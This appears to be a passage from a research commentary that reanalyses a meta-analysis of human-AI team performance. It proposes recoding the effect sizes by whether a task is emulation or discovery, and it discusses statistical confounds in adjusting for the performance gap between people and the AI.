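The type of data is a rough guide to whether a task is emulation or discovery, because people recognise the contents of many images without help, but few have strong intuitions about columns of numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues report the same gain over people alone for both types (an effect size of 0.84). Compared with the better of people or AI alone, however, human-AI teams had an effect size of 0.07 on images and −1.08 on numerical data. The AI therefore seems to have been much further ahead of people on numerical data, yet people gained no more from its assistance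 there. But there were only 24 effect sizes for numerical data, and some images, such as medical scans, belong to discovery tasks.

A proper test would be fairly cheap, because Vaccaro and colleagues have published their data. A researcher could recode the 370 effect sizes in four steps:

1. Two raters who have not seen the results look up who or what produced the correct answers for each task, such as a later event, a laboratory test, an expert or a group of annotators.
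2. They place each task on a scale from emulation to discovery, and separately rate how easily participants could check an answer.
3. The researcher tests whether the gain over people alone increases towards the discovery end, using percentage points as well as g where possible.
4. The researcher repeats the test while adjusting for the size of the performance gap, not just for who was better alone.

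The ratings of verifiability would also allow a fairer test of Fok and Weld's theory than their own table.

The last step is needed because a larger gain from assistance in discovery tasks might only be due to the AI outperforming people by more in those tasks. The unadjusted result would still be useful to anyone who only wants to know where assistance helps most.

The adjustment has its own statistical problem, because the score of people working alone is used to calculate both the gap and the gain. If a control group whose true accuracy is 60% happens to score 57%, the gap and the gain both look 3 points larger than they are. Chance errors like this make the two seem related even if they are not. Researchers with data on individual participants could avoid this by calculating the gap from one half of the control group and the gain from the other half. Berger and colleagues found few public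 datasets with that much detail.

Adjusting for the performance gap between people and the AI also works only if both kinds of task include similar gaps. If the AI led in nearly every discovery task and people led in nearly every emulation task, as with the fake reviews and the birds, no statistical method could separate the effect of task type from the effect of the gap. The researcher would need emulation tasks where the AI is well ahead, such as sorting distorted photographs, and discovery tasks where people match it, such as forecasting by professionals.
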